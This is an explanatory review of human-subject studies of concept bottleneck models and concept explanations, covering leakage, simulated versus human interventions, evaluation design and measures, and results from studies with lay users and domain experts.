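# Human-subject studies of concept explanations and interventions: what lay users and domain experts gain

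## Concept explanations, interventions and the claims made for them

A concept explanation accounts for an AI model's prediction in terms of properties that people have words for, such as a striped chest in a photograph of a bird or irregular pigment in a photograph of skin. Researchers developed these explanations because a neural network computes with many numerical values that mean nothing to the doctor or birdwatcher who uses it. Some models also let the user correct a concept and then recompute the prediction. Most research in the area measures the models. In a smaller number of studies, researchers gave people the explanations and measured whether they benefited.

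Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, illustrate the idea with a bird classifier. The model fails to detect the stripes on a photographed bird's chest and so names the wrong sparrow. Unlike an ordinary classifier, which would give only the wrong name, it also shows which concepts it has and has not detected. The user can therefore notice the error, switch "striped chest" to present, and see the model change its answer to the right species.

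### How a concept bottleneck model works

The classifier in this example is a concept bottleneck model, or CBM. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea under that name and gave it the form that most later work uses. A concept encoder *g* takes the input *x* and produces a list of concept values, *g(x)*, typically one number between 0 and 1 for each concept. A label predictor *f* takes that list and produces the label *y*:

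*y = f(g(x))*

In the basic design, *f* receives only the concept values, not the photograph, which is why the design has "bottleneck" in its name. In an intervention, the user replaces some of the values in *g(x)*, and *f* runs again on the altered list.

In an invented example, *f* chooses between two sparrow species, A and B, by adding the weights of the concepts present: +2 for a striped chest, −1 for a white throat and −0.5 for a crested head. A positive score *s* means species A, and the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^−s). The encoder has detected only the white throat.

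| | Striped chest (+2) | White throat (−1) | Crested head (−0.5) | Score | Probability of A | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As detected | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 | B |
| User sets striped chest to present | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.73 | A |
| User also sets crested head to present | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.62 | A |

One edit flips the label. In the last row, the user tries the same control to see what the crest would change, and learns that it would not change the label. The calculation is the same whether or not the user is right. If the chest was plain and the user mistook a shadow for stripes, the edit that flips the label turns a correct label into a wrong one.

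Koh and colleagues stress that a user who intervenes changes a value inside the model and learns only how the model responds. They give the example of swelling, which may accompany severe arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can make its grade for the knee more accurate, but reducing the swelling would not improve the arthritis.

To build a CBM, developers need training examples with both concept annotations and labels. They can train *g* and *f* separately using the true concept values, or train *g* first and then fit *f* to its outputs. They can also train both jointly, with one objective that rewards accurate concepts and accurate labels. Under joint training, the encoder's concept values can shift towards whatever helps predict the label, which matters to anyone who later edits those values.

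### Concepts found in a model that already exists

Many models have no bottleneck, so analysts look for concepts in them after training. The best-known method is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. The analyst collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. After running both sets through the network, the analyst fits a linear classifier that separates the internal activations of one set from those of the other. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents "stripes". For a class such as zebra, TCAV calculates the share of images for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for the class.

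With TCAV the analyst picks the concept in advance, whereas matrix factorisation finds concepts that people then have to interpret. An algorithm takes the network's activations for many image patches, arranged as a matrix with one row per patch, and approximates it as the product of two smaller matrices. One holds a few directions in activation space, called discovered concepts, and the other records how strongly each patch expresses each direction. The analyst shows people the patches that express a direction most strongly, and they have to work out what the patches have in common. Sparse autoencoders serve a related purpose for language models.

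With a CBM, the user has to trust that the number beside a word such as "striped" tracks stripes. A discovered concept comes without a word, so users have to interpret it themselves, and two viewers may describe it differently.

They also differ in what the user can do. Koh and colleagues point out that even when some combination of neurons predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to alter the activations to change only that concept. This is less true than it was in 2020. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) cites work in which researchers steered language models through individual autoencoder features. Koh and colleagues also found that concepts recovered after training were less accurate. On knee x-rays, TCAV-style linear probes had an average error of 0.68 in estimating clinical concepts, against about 0.53 for bottleneck models. On birds,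 the probes got about 9% of the attributes wrong, against 3% for bottleneck models.

### Leakage, or what else a concept value can carry

The bottleneck restricts information less than the formula suggests. An encoder usually outputs values such as 0.4 or 0.93 rather than exactly 0 or 1, and these values can carry information unrelated to the concept, an effect researchers call leakage.

Suppose the invented sparrow model is shown a bird of species A with a plain chest, no white throat and no crest, standing in long grass. Most training pictures of species A had grass in them, and the encoder now outputs 0.4 for "striped chest" whenever there is grass. Since 0.4 is below the usual threshold of 0.5, the screen lists the stripes as absent. But *f* uses the 0.4 itself, so the score is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, the probability of A is 0.69, and the label is right. When a careful user correctly sets the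 value to exactly 0, the prediction gets worse, because the score falls to 0 and the probability of A falls to 0.50.

In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) define leakage as the accuracy a model achieves above the maximum possible from the true concepts alone. They give the same reason why interventions can then backfire, which is that a human edit supplies only the intended information and removes the extra information the model was using.

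An experiment with handwritten digits shows how large the surplus can be. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) took a set of digits containing no fours or fives and trained an encoder on just two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two values. The true value of both concepts is "no" for every image, so the second network should have scored 50%, but it scored 69%. The encoder's probability for "four" varies with the shape of the digit, because it depends on how far the image lies from the encoder's boundary for fours, and the second network used that variation. A reader of the explanation would conclude that resemblance to the concept "four" is evidence about oddness, and could not tell from the concept names that the network was using other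 information about the digit's shape.

In a medical model, the same mistake could harm a patient. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. In training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the value for tumour grade. A clinician who corrects a wrong grade would then shift the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade. Parisini and colleagues distinguish this kind of leakage, where a concept value carries extra information about the label, from leakage where it carries extra information about the other concepts.

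Researchers disagree on whether forcing every concept value to 0 or 1 prevents leakage. Parisini and colleagues hold that separately trained models with binary values cannot leak, by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless binary concepts can capture more about the data than expected, and suspect that leakage may always be an issue. Part of the disagreement seems to be about what "leakage" means. Parisini and colleagues count only the information a learned value carries beyond the true concept. A meaningless binary concept may predict the label through its true value alone, which would not count as leakage under that definition. The user has a problem either way, because the concept's name does not explain why it is useful.

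Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model confined to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. On bird photographs with only 22 concepts, a CBM with 500 extra unlabelled values in its bottleneck reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for a model built to avoid leakage. Both models detected the named concepts about equally well, and with suitable training the leaky model also improved when given simulated corrections.

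Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a user cannot fully reconstruct the leaky model's reasoning from the concepts, but replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions. The parallel seems inexact, because a non-leaky model's label depends only on the displayed concepts, even if that label is often wrong. It is hard to tell from concept accuracy and label weights, the kind of evidence Espinosa Zarlenga uses, whether the accurate model or the transparent one would serve a user better.

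### The simulated interventions of 2020

The claim that interventions help comes from Koh and colleagues, who tested it on two tasks. In one, the model used ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to grade knee osteoarthritis in x-rays on a four-level scale. In the other, it used 112 attributes to identify 200 species of bird. Before any intervention, the bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than ordinary networks on the x-rays and somewhat less accurate on the birds.

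A program made the interventions. For each test image, it looked up the recorded true value of a concept, replaced the model's prediction with it, and ran *f* again. On the x-rays, it took the concepts in a fixed order that the researchers had worked out on separate data. Replacing just two concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. On the birds, it corrected related attributes as a group, such as all the wing colours, and took the groups in random order. Accuracy also rose substantially, but only after several groups had been corrected.

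No person took part in Koh and colleagues' experiments, and Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) made this the starting point of their own experiments in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Koh and colleagues called their bird results optimistic because the simulation assumes that human experts never misidentify a concept. They wrote that the x-ray results hint that a radiologist with the model might do better than either alone, but that showing this would take more careful human studies.

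Even in simulation, correcting concepts did not always improve predictions. In a jointly trained x-ray model that put too little weight on accurate concepts, replacing predicted values with true ones slightly increased the error. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) tested partial corrections in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, since a real user will correct a few concepts and leave the rest. They built bird models with 50 named concepts plus extra unlabelled values, and had a program correct the concepts in 512 random orders. They had trained some of these models specifically to do well once every concept was correct. For those models, 91.2% of the orders still passed through a point where the average loss was higher than with no correction. The increases were small, and a further training penalty reduced the share to 51.4%. A user who stops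 after correcting two concepts may well be at one of those points without knowing it.

### Claims that need people to test them

Tests in which a program supplies the true concept values show that the model can use correct information. To get the same benefit, a person has to look at the concepts, notice that one is wrong, know the right value, bother to enter it, and then judge the new label. Any of these steps can fail. In the study by Bogani and colleagues, roughly a third of the participants given the intervention controls never used them.

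Researchers make several claims for concept explanations, and some could be true while others are false. One is that a doctor who sees the concepts will know why the model gave its answer. However, someone can read a correct list of concepts and still misjudge how much each one counts. Another claim is that users will detect errors. Bogani and colleagues describe an assumption behind CBMs that people will notice when the model has missed a concept or found one that is not there, and will rely on it less in those cases.

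Bias discovery is harder than spotting a single error because the user must recognise a pattern in what the model relies on. Furby and colleagues suggest that interventions could help, since changing a concept shows how much the label depends on it. But this works only for listed concepts, and in the invented sparrow model the problem came from the grass, which was not listed.

Another claim is that people will make better decisions, which is presumably what a hospital would be paying for. This does not follow from the other claims, because someone may understand a model well and still accept its mistakes, or may already be so good at the task that the model adds nothing. Nor does it follow that trust in the model will be justified. Trust that rises whether or not the model is right is a hazard, so a study has to compare how much people trust the model with how often that trust is warranted.

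The answers may also depend on who the people are. Lay participants have no professional knowledge of the task. They can usually see whether a bird's chest has stripes, but may not understand "plaque" and "scale", two of the dermatological terms in the skin dataset that Furby and colleagues used. Domain experts, such as dermatologists, know those terms and can often make the diagnosis unaided, so they are better able to correct the model but may gain less from it. AI experts know how such models work and might suspect leakage when accuracy looks too good, but they are lay people on questions about skin. People with one kind of expertise do not necessarily have the other. Furby and colleagues recorded computing experience separately from dermatological skill. Their 12 dermatology participants all agreed that they could diagnose skin disease from images, but their answers about computing experience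 ranged from "strongly disagree" to "agree".

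## How the studies are designed and what they measure

Researchers testing whether a concept explanation helps anyone have to decide who takes part, what the participants do, what counts as success and what to compare the explanation with. These choices can determine whether the same explanation looks useful or useless.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels. At the application-grounded level, real users do the real task. For example, doctors who would use a diagnostic model diagnose patients with it. Researchers may shorten the task to make experts easier to recruit. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want the model's explanations compared with ones written by people.

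At the human-grounded level, lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or work out what would have to change to get a different one. In *ConEx* (2026), for example, 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and picked the best match from five candidate explanations. They also wrote a word or two describing each concept they recognised, so the researchers could check whether different people saw the same thing. Studies like this are cheap and can recruit many people, but the participants don't make decisions with the model's help.

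The functionally-grounded level involves no people. Researchers score the explanation on a formal proxy for quality, such as how few concepts it uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy. The simulated interventions of Koh and colleagues belong at this level, as does *ConSim* (2025), which used language models in place of users. *ConSim* presents its results as an approximation that could justify later studies with people but not replace them.

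Few papers on explainable AI test their methods with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on the subject in a large database but identified only 128, or 0.7%, that did so. This is probably an undercount, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment", and their published search terms do not include "user study". They respond that even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be only 7%. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences in which one in five included an evaluation with users. Some of the 128 human evaluations were also thin. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and many simply asked participants whether the explanation was explainable.

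### What each outcome measure can show

In a forward-prediction test, participants use an explanation to predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. Success shows that they can work out how the model responds. But people who know the subject can also score well by giving the correct answer, since a good model usually gives it too. To guard against this, *Beyond Attribution* (2024) used a deliberately counter-intuitive explanation to screen its participants, who were computer science students, for people who would predict from the explanation and not from their own judgement. Even a perfect score doesn't show whether someone would notice that the model had made a mistake.

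In bias discovery tasks, participants try to identify which features the model relies on, including ones it should ignore. If the researchers planted the bias, they know the right answer, but they still need to count false alarms, because a participant who says the model uses every feature will find every bias. Participants told to look for a bias are also more alert to one than a busy clinician would be.

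Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that people get right with the model's help. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, urged researchers to evaluate the person and the machine working together, not just one or the other. However, high team accuracy does not mean that people understood anything. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that users who accept everything an accurate system recommends will do well even if they cannot tell good advice from bad.

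The simplest measure of over-reliance is how often participants follow the model when it is wrong, but this includes people who would have made the same mistake unaided. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter measure. Participants decide alone, see the advice and decide again, and only a switch from a correct answer to a wrong one counts as over-reliance. However, committing to an answer first may change how people treat the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also requires the person's own prediction, and uses it to work out how well a team could do if it combined the person's and the model's predictions perfectly.

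How often users agree with a model is easy to record, but a study that reports only agreement cannot show whether they judged its recommendations well. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model that is right 66.7% of the time and users who follow it 66.7% of the time. The users' accuracy is 100% if they reject only wrong recommendations and 33.3% if they reject only correct ones, but agreement is the same in both cases.

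Confidence ratings show how sure people feel. Bogani and colleagues used a 13-point scale from certain of one class to certain of the other, with the midpoint meaning a guess. Higher confidence, like higher trust, is an improvement only if it accompanies correct answers.

Trust questionnaires ask participants about the model instead of the decision. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies and found that several measured trust with a single statement, such as "I trust the system's recommendation". They warn that one item cannot cover the different things people mean by trust. They also report that self-reported trust and behaviour are often weakly related, and that some people say they trust a model but do not follow its suggestions. They therefore recommend measuring both.

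Some evaluations collect only ratings. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), which introduces a method for building concept bottleneck models, people rated statements about the explanations, including whether there was a clear causal relationship between explanation and prediction. The survey drew 39 responses and used only images that the method had classified correctly, so respondents never saw an explanation of a mistake. Their ratings can show that the explanations seemed sensible, but not that anyone would have caught an error.

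The System Causability Scale is a standard questionnaire about explanations. Holzinger, Carrington and Müller modelled it on a 1980s usability questionnaire in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (2019). Respondents rate ten statements from 1 to 5, such as "I did not need support to understand the explanations", and the researcher divides the total by 50. The paper illustrates the scale with one doctor's ratings of a heart-disease risk calculator, which scored 0.86.

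The lowest possible score on this scale is 0.2, and someone who answers "neutral" throughout scores 0.6. Furby and colleagues treat 0.68 as an average response. Holzinger and colleagues give 68 out of 100 as the average for the older usability scale, on which neutral answers score 50, so the benchmark probably does not apply here. All ten statements also favour the explanation, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will raise the score. Bogani and colleagues reduced this risk in their trust questionnaire by reversing the wording of three of its eight items.

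Furby and colleagues gave the scale to lay participants as well as experts, although it includes statements about "my work" and medical guidelines. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, checked an Italian translation with content-validity ratings and user interviews. Such checks can show that the questions are clear and relevant, but not that people who give high scores use the explanations well.

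### Splitting team accuracy by whether the model is right

If the model is right on a share *p* of the cases, then:

*team accuracy = p × (accuracy when the model is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when it is wrong)*

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. With interface A, people are correct on 90% of the cases the model gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. With interface B, the figures are 88% and 60%.

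| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the model is right | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy when the model is wrong | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Team accuracy, *p* = 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.824 |
| Agreement with the model, *p* = 0.80 | 0.840 | 0.784 |
| Team accuracy, *p* = 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.866 |

Overall accuracy differs by only 2.4 percentage points, which a small study would easily miss. But users of B resist 50% more of the model's errors than users of A do. The agreement row assumes only two labels, so anyone who rejects a wrong label gives the right one. Agreement is lower with B, so a researcher who used agreement to measure trust would report that the better interface had reduced trust.

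The last row shows that B is not always better. If the two accuracy rates stay the same, A overtakes B once the model is right more than about 91% of the time, because B's users then catch too few extra errors to make up for the correct advice they reject. The ranking therefore depends partly on *p*, which the researchers often choose. Bogani and colleagues gave each participant eight cases that the model classified correctly and two that it did not. That 80% accuracy is close to the bird model's 81.4% on its test set. Their email model, which sorted legitimate messages from fraudulent ones, was right 92.3% of the time, so participants saw its errors more than twice as often as they would have in ordinary use.

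Researchers have good reason to show participants more model errors than they would normally see, because a participant who sees ten cases from a very accurate model may never see it fail. To estimate how a team would perform elsewhere, a reader can take the team's accuracy when the model is right and its accuracy when the model is wrong, and weight each by how often that happens in the new setting. Even then, the two accuracies may shift, since people who rarely see a model fail may stop checking it.

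### The ladder of comparison conditions

A study can separate the effects of the prediction, the explanation and the intervention by adding them one at a time across four levels of support. Participants work with no support, with the predicted label only, with the label and the concepts, or with the label and concepts they can edit.

| Step | Question it answers | What is lost without the lower rung |
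|---|---|---|
| No support → label only | Does the model's prediction help? | Whether people with the model do better than they would alone |
| Label only → concepts shown | Does the explanation add anything to the prediction? | Whether a benefit came from the concepts or just from the label |
| Concepts shown → concepts editable | Does editing add anything to seeing the concepts? | Whether a benefit came from the intervention or just from the display |

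A study that compares only the conditions with the least and the most assistance can't separate the effects of each kind of assistance. If accuracy rises, the label alone may account for the whole gain. Comparing several kinds of explanation only with one another doesn't show whether any of them helps. Rong and colleagues point out that one will always rank first, even if none is better than no explanation.

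Bogani and colleagues ran all four conditions and criticised earlier work for leaving some out. The lay study by Furby and colleagues had no unaided group. Their study with dermatology participants also lacked a label-only group and a group that could see the concepts without editing them, so it cannot show how much of those experts' accuracy came from the model, the concepts or the editing.

The timing of the test also matters. Bogani and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Das and colleagues in which participants played a game unaided, then with concept explanations, then unaided again. The improvement between the two unaided rounds measures how well the explanations taught the game. An explanation might teach well but give little help during a decision, or the reverse.

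Even the full set of study conditions does not separate two effects of showing people the concepts. It gives them the model's concept values, but it also tells them which features are worth looking at. Someone who has never compared two sparrows may benefit just from reading "striped chest" on the screen. Adding a group that sees the list of concepts without the model's values would separate the two effects. Random explanations, which Rong and colleagues recommend as a baseline for comparing methods, test whether people respond to having any explanation at all.

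### Comparing lay people with experts

If concept explanations improve lay participants' accuracy more in one study than clinicians' accuracy in another, expertise might explain the difference, but so might almost any other difference between the studies. Furby and colleagues had lay people play Blackjack, with 13 participants in each condition, and had 12 dermatology participants judge skin images. The two groups differed in task, number of participants and prior knowledge. They were also used to different stakes, since a dermatologist's mistakes can harm patients.

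Experts also have less room to improve, so which group benefits more can depend on how a study measures improvement. If explanations raise lay people's accuracy from 60% to 70% and experts' from 90% to 95%, lay people gain twice as many percentage points, but experts eliminate half of their errors and lay people only a quarter.

Lay users and domain experts may also want different explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that experts, who group information into larger mental units, may prefer a larger and more sophisticated model that confirms facts they know. A display of six concepts that suits a beginner might therefore seem crude to a specialist.

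Direct comparisons of lay users and domain experts seem to be rare. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies of explanations. Of these, 152 were aimed only at lay users, 14 only at domain experts, and 9 at both domain and technical experts. The review's five user categories together cover 217 of the studies, and none combines lay people with domain experts. In 107 of the 152 lay studies, Peters and Carman found no sign that the researchers had asked about participants' technical background, so some participants labelled lay may have been programmers. Suh and colleagues also found many papers that used students to test tools meant for doctors, pilots or security specialists.

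Researchers can give lay users and domain experts the same task under the same conditions, as in a comparison that used images of butterflies and chest x-rays. This removes differences in materials, but the groups may still differ in age, motivation and experience with software. The task must also be possible for beginners without being trivial for experts.

Researchers can instead start with lay people and teach a randomly chosen half of them about the domain. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the halves is much easier to attribute to domain knowledge. But an hour's lesson does not give people what a clinician learns over years of practice, such as how often each disease occurs and which signs mislead.

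A third approach is to invent a domain in which nobody is an expert, such as the made-up animals of the Two4Two dataset. The researchers decide which features matter and know that no participant has seen them before. This tests the explanation without interference from prior knowledge, but it cannot show how a specialist would weigh the model against what they already know. Rong and colleagues caution that even slight differences between a stand-in task and the real application may invalidate the findings for it.

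### Sample sizes, repeated answers and missing participants

In a between-subjects design, each participant experiences one condition, while in a within-subjects design, each experiences all of them. Rong and colleagues found that slightly more than 55% of the studies in their survey were between-subjects, about 30% were within-subjects, and the rest mixed the two. A within-subjects study needs fewer people because it compares each person with themselves, which is useful when participants are hard to recruit, as radiologists are. However, people can carry what they learn from one condition into the next. For example, someone who has seen the concepts knows what to look for in a later condition that doesn't show them. Varying the order of the conditions spreads this effect across them but doesn't remove it.

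Small groups give imprecise results. Suppose participants' accuracy scores typically vary by about 15 points around the group average. With 13 people in each of two groups, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 12 points. With 85 in each, it is about 4.5 points. Bogani and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed 340 participants, 85 for each condition, to have an 82% chance of detecting a small effect. Such calculations are unusual. Peters and Carman found that 88.2% of the studies they reviewed gave no justification for their sample size, and 68.2% drew conclusions about people or users in general.

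Expert studies are usually even smaller. Rong and colleagues mention one with fourteen medical professionals and another with five radiologists. Finding no benefit in groups this small is weak evidence that there is none. Concluding that lay people gained more than experts requires a test of the difference between the two groups' gains. It is not enough that only the lay result was statistically significant.

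Asking each person more questions adds less information than the number of answers suggests. One person's answers tend to be correlated because some people are consistently more careful than others. If that correlation is 0.1, 850 answers, ten from each of 85 people, carry about as much information as 450 independent ones. Bogani and colleagues accounted for this with a statistical model that gives each participant and each item its own baseline.

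A study's test items need as much scrutiny as its participants. In the bird study, each participant saw ten images from a pool of 20, of which the model misclassified only four. The figures for accuracy when the model is wrong therefore rest on two answers per person and four photographs in all, so one unusually misleading photograph could shift them noticeably.

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but dropouts and exclusions can make them differ later. Bogani and colleagues excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited for the bird study, 196 of them for failing an attention check. Of those 196, 130 were in the no-support group and only 9 were in the group with editable concepts. The researchers suggest that people without AI support were not used to reading text on the screen and overlooked the instructions. If the checks instead removed less careful people, the remaining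 no-support group was unusually careful, and the study may understate how much the model helped.

Exclusions had depleted some groups more than others, so Bogani and colleagues assigned the last 151 recruits to those groups instead of at random. They got the same results when they analysed only the first 400 recruits, all randomly assigned. This check addresses the change in assignment, but not the uneven exclusions.

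In simulations, *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) shows that keeping everyone in the analysis pulls the estimated effect towards zero, because the estimate averages over people who were not paying attention. Keeping only those who pass every check also gives a biased estimate when the checks are imperfect. A safer plan is to check attention before participants encounter their condition, so that the condition cannot affect who fails. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a survey experiment about TikTok, planned to do this and to test whether dropout differed between groups. If it did, the study would reweight the data and calculate trimming bounds. To calculate these bounds, a researcher removes the highest scorers from the group that lost fewer people until both groups have lost the same share, then starts again, removing the lowest scorers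 instead. The two results give a range for the effect, provided the condition pushes dropout in only one direction.

Excluding participants based on how they used the model raises a similar problem. When Bogani and colleagues excluded bird-study participants who never edited a concept, the editable group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86% and became significantly higher than the label-only group's. But the participants who edited may have been more motivated, and the label-only group still included its less motivated members. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the same exclusion produced no comparable improvement in the email study. That is some evidence against the motivation explanation, though motivation may matter more for studying unfamiliar birds than for reading emails.

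## Can people recognise, use and supply the concepts?

Researchers have tested separately whether people can recognise concepts, work out how they lead to a label, and supply better concept values than the model's own. They mostly used crowdworkers and photographs of birds or buildings. The participants made no real decisions, but the results help show which of these steps fail.

### Recognising concepts in a photograph

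Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, showed 125 crowdworkers photographs of everyday places such as shops, homes and hotels. Three groups got a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, such as "bed" or "sofa", and ticked the ones they could see. The screen also showed an explanation for each of four scene types, in which each concept had a positive or negative weight, and a score for each type that updated as participants ticked concepts. They then guessed which of the four types the model had predicted. A fourth group had no concepts to tick and instead saw, for each scene type, ten photographs that the model had assigned to it.

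| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Photographs per participant | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Share of the concepts present that participants recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | n/a |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Accuracy in predicting the model's output | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

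Participants in the 32-concept group of *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023) saw only five photographs each because, according to the supplement, the study became too long and overwhelming with all ten.

Even with eight concepts, participants missed more than a quarter of those present, which were mostly ordinary objects that need no training to identify. With 32, they missed more than two in five. Scores varied so much within each group that the 15-point drop has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the decline is probably real but its size is uncertain. Some of the decline may have come from crowdworkers hurrying through 32 tick boxes rather than failing to recognise the concepts. The recognition score also ignores false alarms, so someone who ticked every box would have scored 100%.

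The prediction scores need more careful interpretation than the recognition scores, because Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which ticking the concepts correctly would give the highest score to the label the model had chosen. A participant who recognised every concept could therefore have scored 100% by picking the highest total, without understanding anything about the model. The scores of about 64% are well above the 25% expected from guessing, but the whole shortfall from 100% comes from mistakes in ticking.

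For the three concept groups, the researchers calculated these figures from the ticks, assuming that each participant would choose the scene type with the highest score. The example-image group had no ticks, so its 60% must reflect the participants' own guesses. The study therefore compares how the concept groups would have done by following the scores with how the example-image group actually did. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concept explanations offer "little to no advantage" over example images. With 25 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 15 points, so the data are also compatible with a sizeable advantage or a disadvantage.

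Surprisingly, prediction hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts even though recognition got worse, possibly because the concepts in a long explanation have unequal weights. In an example from the paper, an explanation of the label "bedroom" uses 37 concepts. The bed has a weight of 4.2, while the flower and the spotlight have weights of magnitude 0.1. Overlooking the flower would barely affect someone's prediction, but looking for it still takes time.

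### Where the limit of 32 concepts comes from

Ramaswamy and colleagues put the upper limit for a useful explanation at 32 concepts. That would rule out many existing models, including Koh and colleagues' bird model, which uses 112 concepts. But no participant worked with more than 32 concepts, so the performance results can't show a change at that point. Participants were already worse at recognising concepts with 16 than with 8.

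Ramaswamy and colleagues showed participants explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts and asked which they would prefer. Bar charts showed how many of the model's predictions each explanation accounted for correctly. Of the participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64, which leaves 12% for 4. Ramaswamy and colleagues emphasise that 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, but 73% also chose fewer than 32, and the median choice was 16.

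The votes also depended on the bar charts. One participant preferred 16 concepts because adding more improved correctness only slightly. A model that needed 50 concepts before its explanations became accurate would have produced different charts and probably different votes. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers debugging a model might put up with longer explanations than lay users.

These lay participants said they would accept roughly 32 concepts at most, given one set of trade-offs. On performance alone, eight looks best of the three lengths tested, because participants recognised more of the concepts, took less than half as long as with 32, and were no worse at prediction.

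### Predicting the label from the concepts

Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, removed the recognition step by hiding the photographs of the birds in the test. Participants first studied eight birds, four from each of two species, with the model's label and a list of the attributes that had contributed most to it. They then saw only the lists for five new birds and said which of the two species the model had predicted, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They could go back to the eight examples at any time.

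The experiment compared three ways of getting from concepts to a label. In a linear predictor, each concept contributes its value multiplied by a weight, *wᵢxᵢ*, as in the invented sparrow model. Dubey and colleagues had designed an alternative called SPAM (Scalable Polynomial Additive Models), which also has weights for pairs of concepts:

*contribution of a pair = wᵢⱼ × √(xᵢxⱼ)*

With SPAM, a striped chest and a white throat can count for more together than they do separately. Taking the square root of the product of two concept values keeps pairs on a similar scale to single concepts. Values of 0.5 and 0.6 give about 0.55, whereas multiplying them alone would give 0.3. The third predictor was an ordinary neural network given the same concepts. Its explanations came from LIME, which approximates a network's behaviour near one input with a linear formula.

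When each explanation had seven terms, participants correctly predicted the model's output 71% of the time with SPAM, 67% with the linear predictor and 65% with LIME.

This result doesn't settle whether concept explanations are better than other kinds, because all three groups read lists of bird attributes. There was no group with heatmaps, example images or no explanation. The study compares different ways of combining and weighting concepts. It gives fairly good evidence that people could predict SPAM's output from its explanations better than they could predict the network's output from LIME's (*p* ≈ 0.0002). The evidence that SPAM did better than the plain linear list is weaker. Dubey and colleagues report *p* = 0.038 from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction, and a two-sided test would not have been significant at the usual 5% level.

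The absolute scores are probably too high. Each experiment had 150 participants, but Dubey and colleagues dropped everyone who got the first of the five test birds wrong and averaged the remaining participants' other four answers. This filter would remove about half of the people who were guessing and almost none of those who understood the explanations. In the extreme case where every participant either understood perfectly or guessed, a score of 71% after the filter would correspond to about 63% before it. The explanations can also affect who passes the filter, as they can with the exclusions in the bird study by Bogani and colleagues.

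Participants who passed the filter got about three in ten answers wrong even with the best explanation, although the birds should have been easy to tell apart. One task paired the Baltimore oriole with the Pacific loon, and another paired the western gull with the purple finch. Participants had only eight examples to learn from, and the whole task took about three minutes.

Dubey and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations, and their results suggest that SPAM's lead over LIME did not come from showing people more concepts. A pair counts as one term but mentions two concepts, so a seven-term SPAM explanation, with 3.1 pairs on average, mentions about ten concepts. But accuracy peaked at seven terms for both methods, and longer LIME explanations made people worse at the task. Unlike the limit of 32, this peak is based on how well people performed, though it may not carry over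 to tasks where people have more time or can see the picture.

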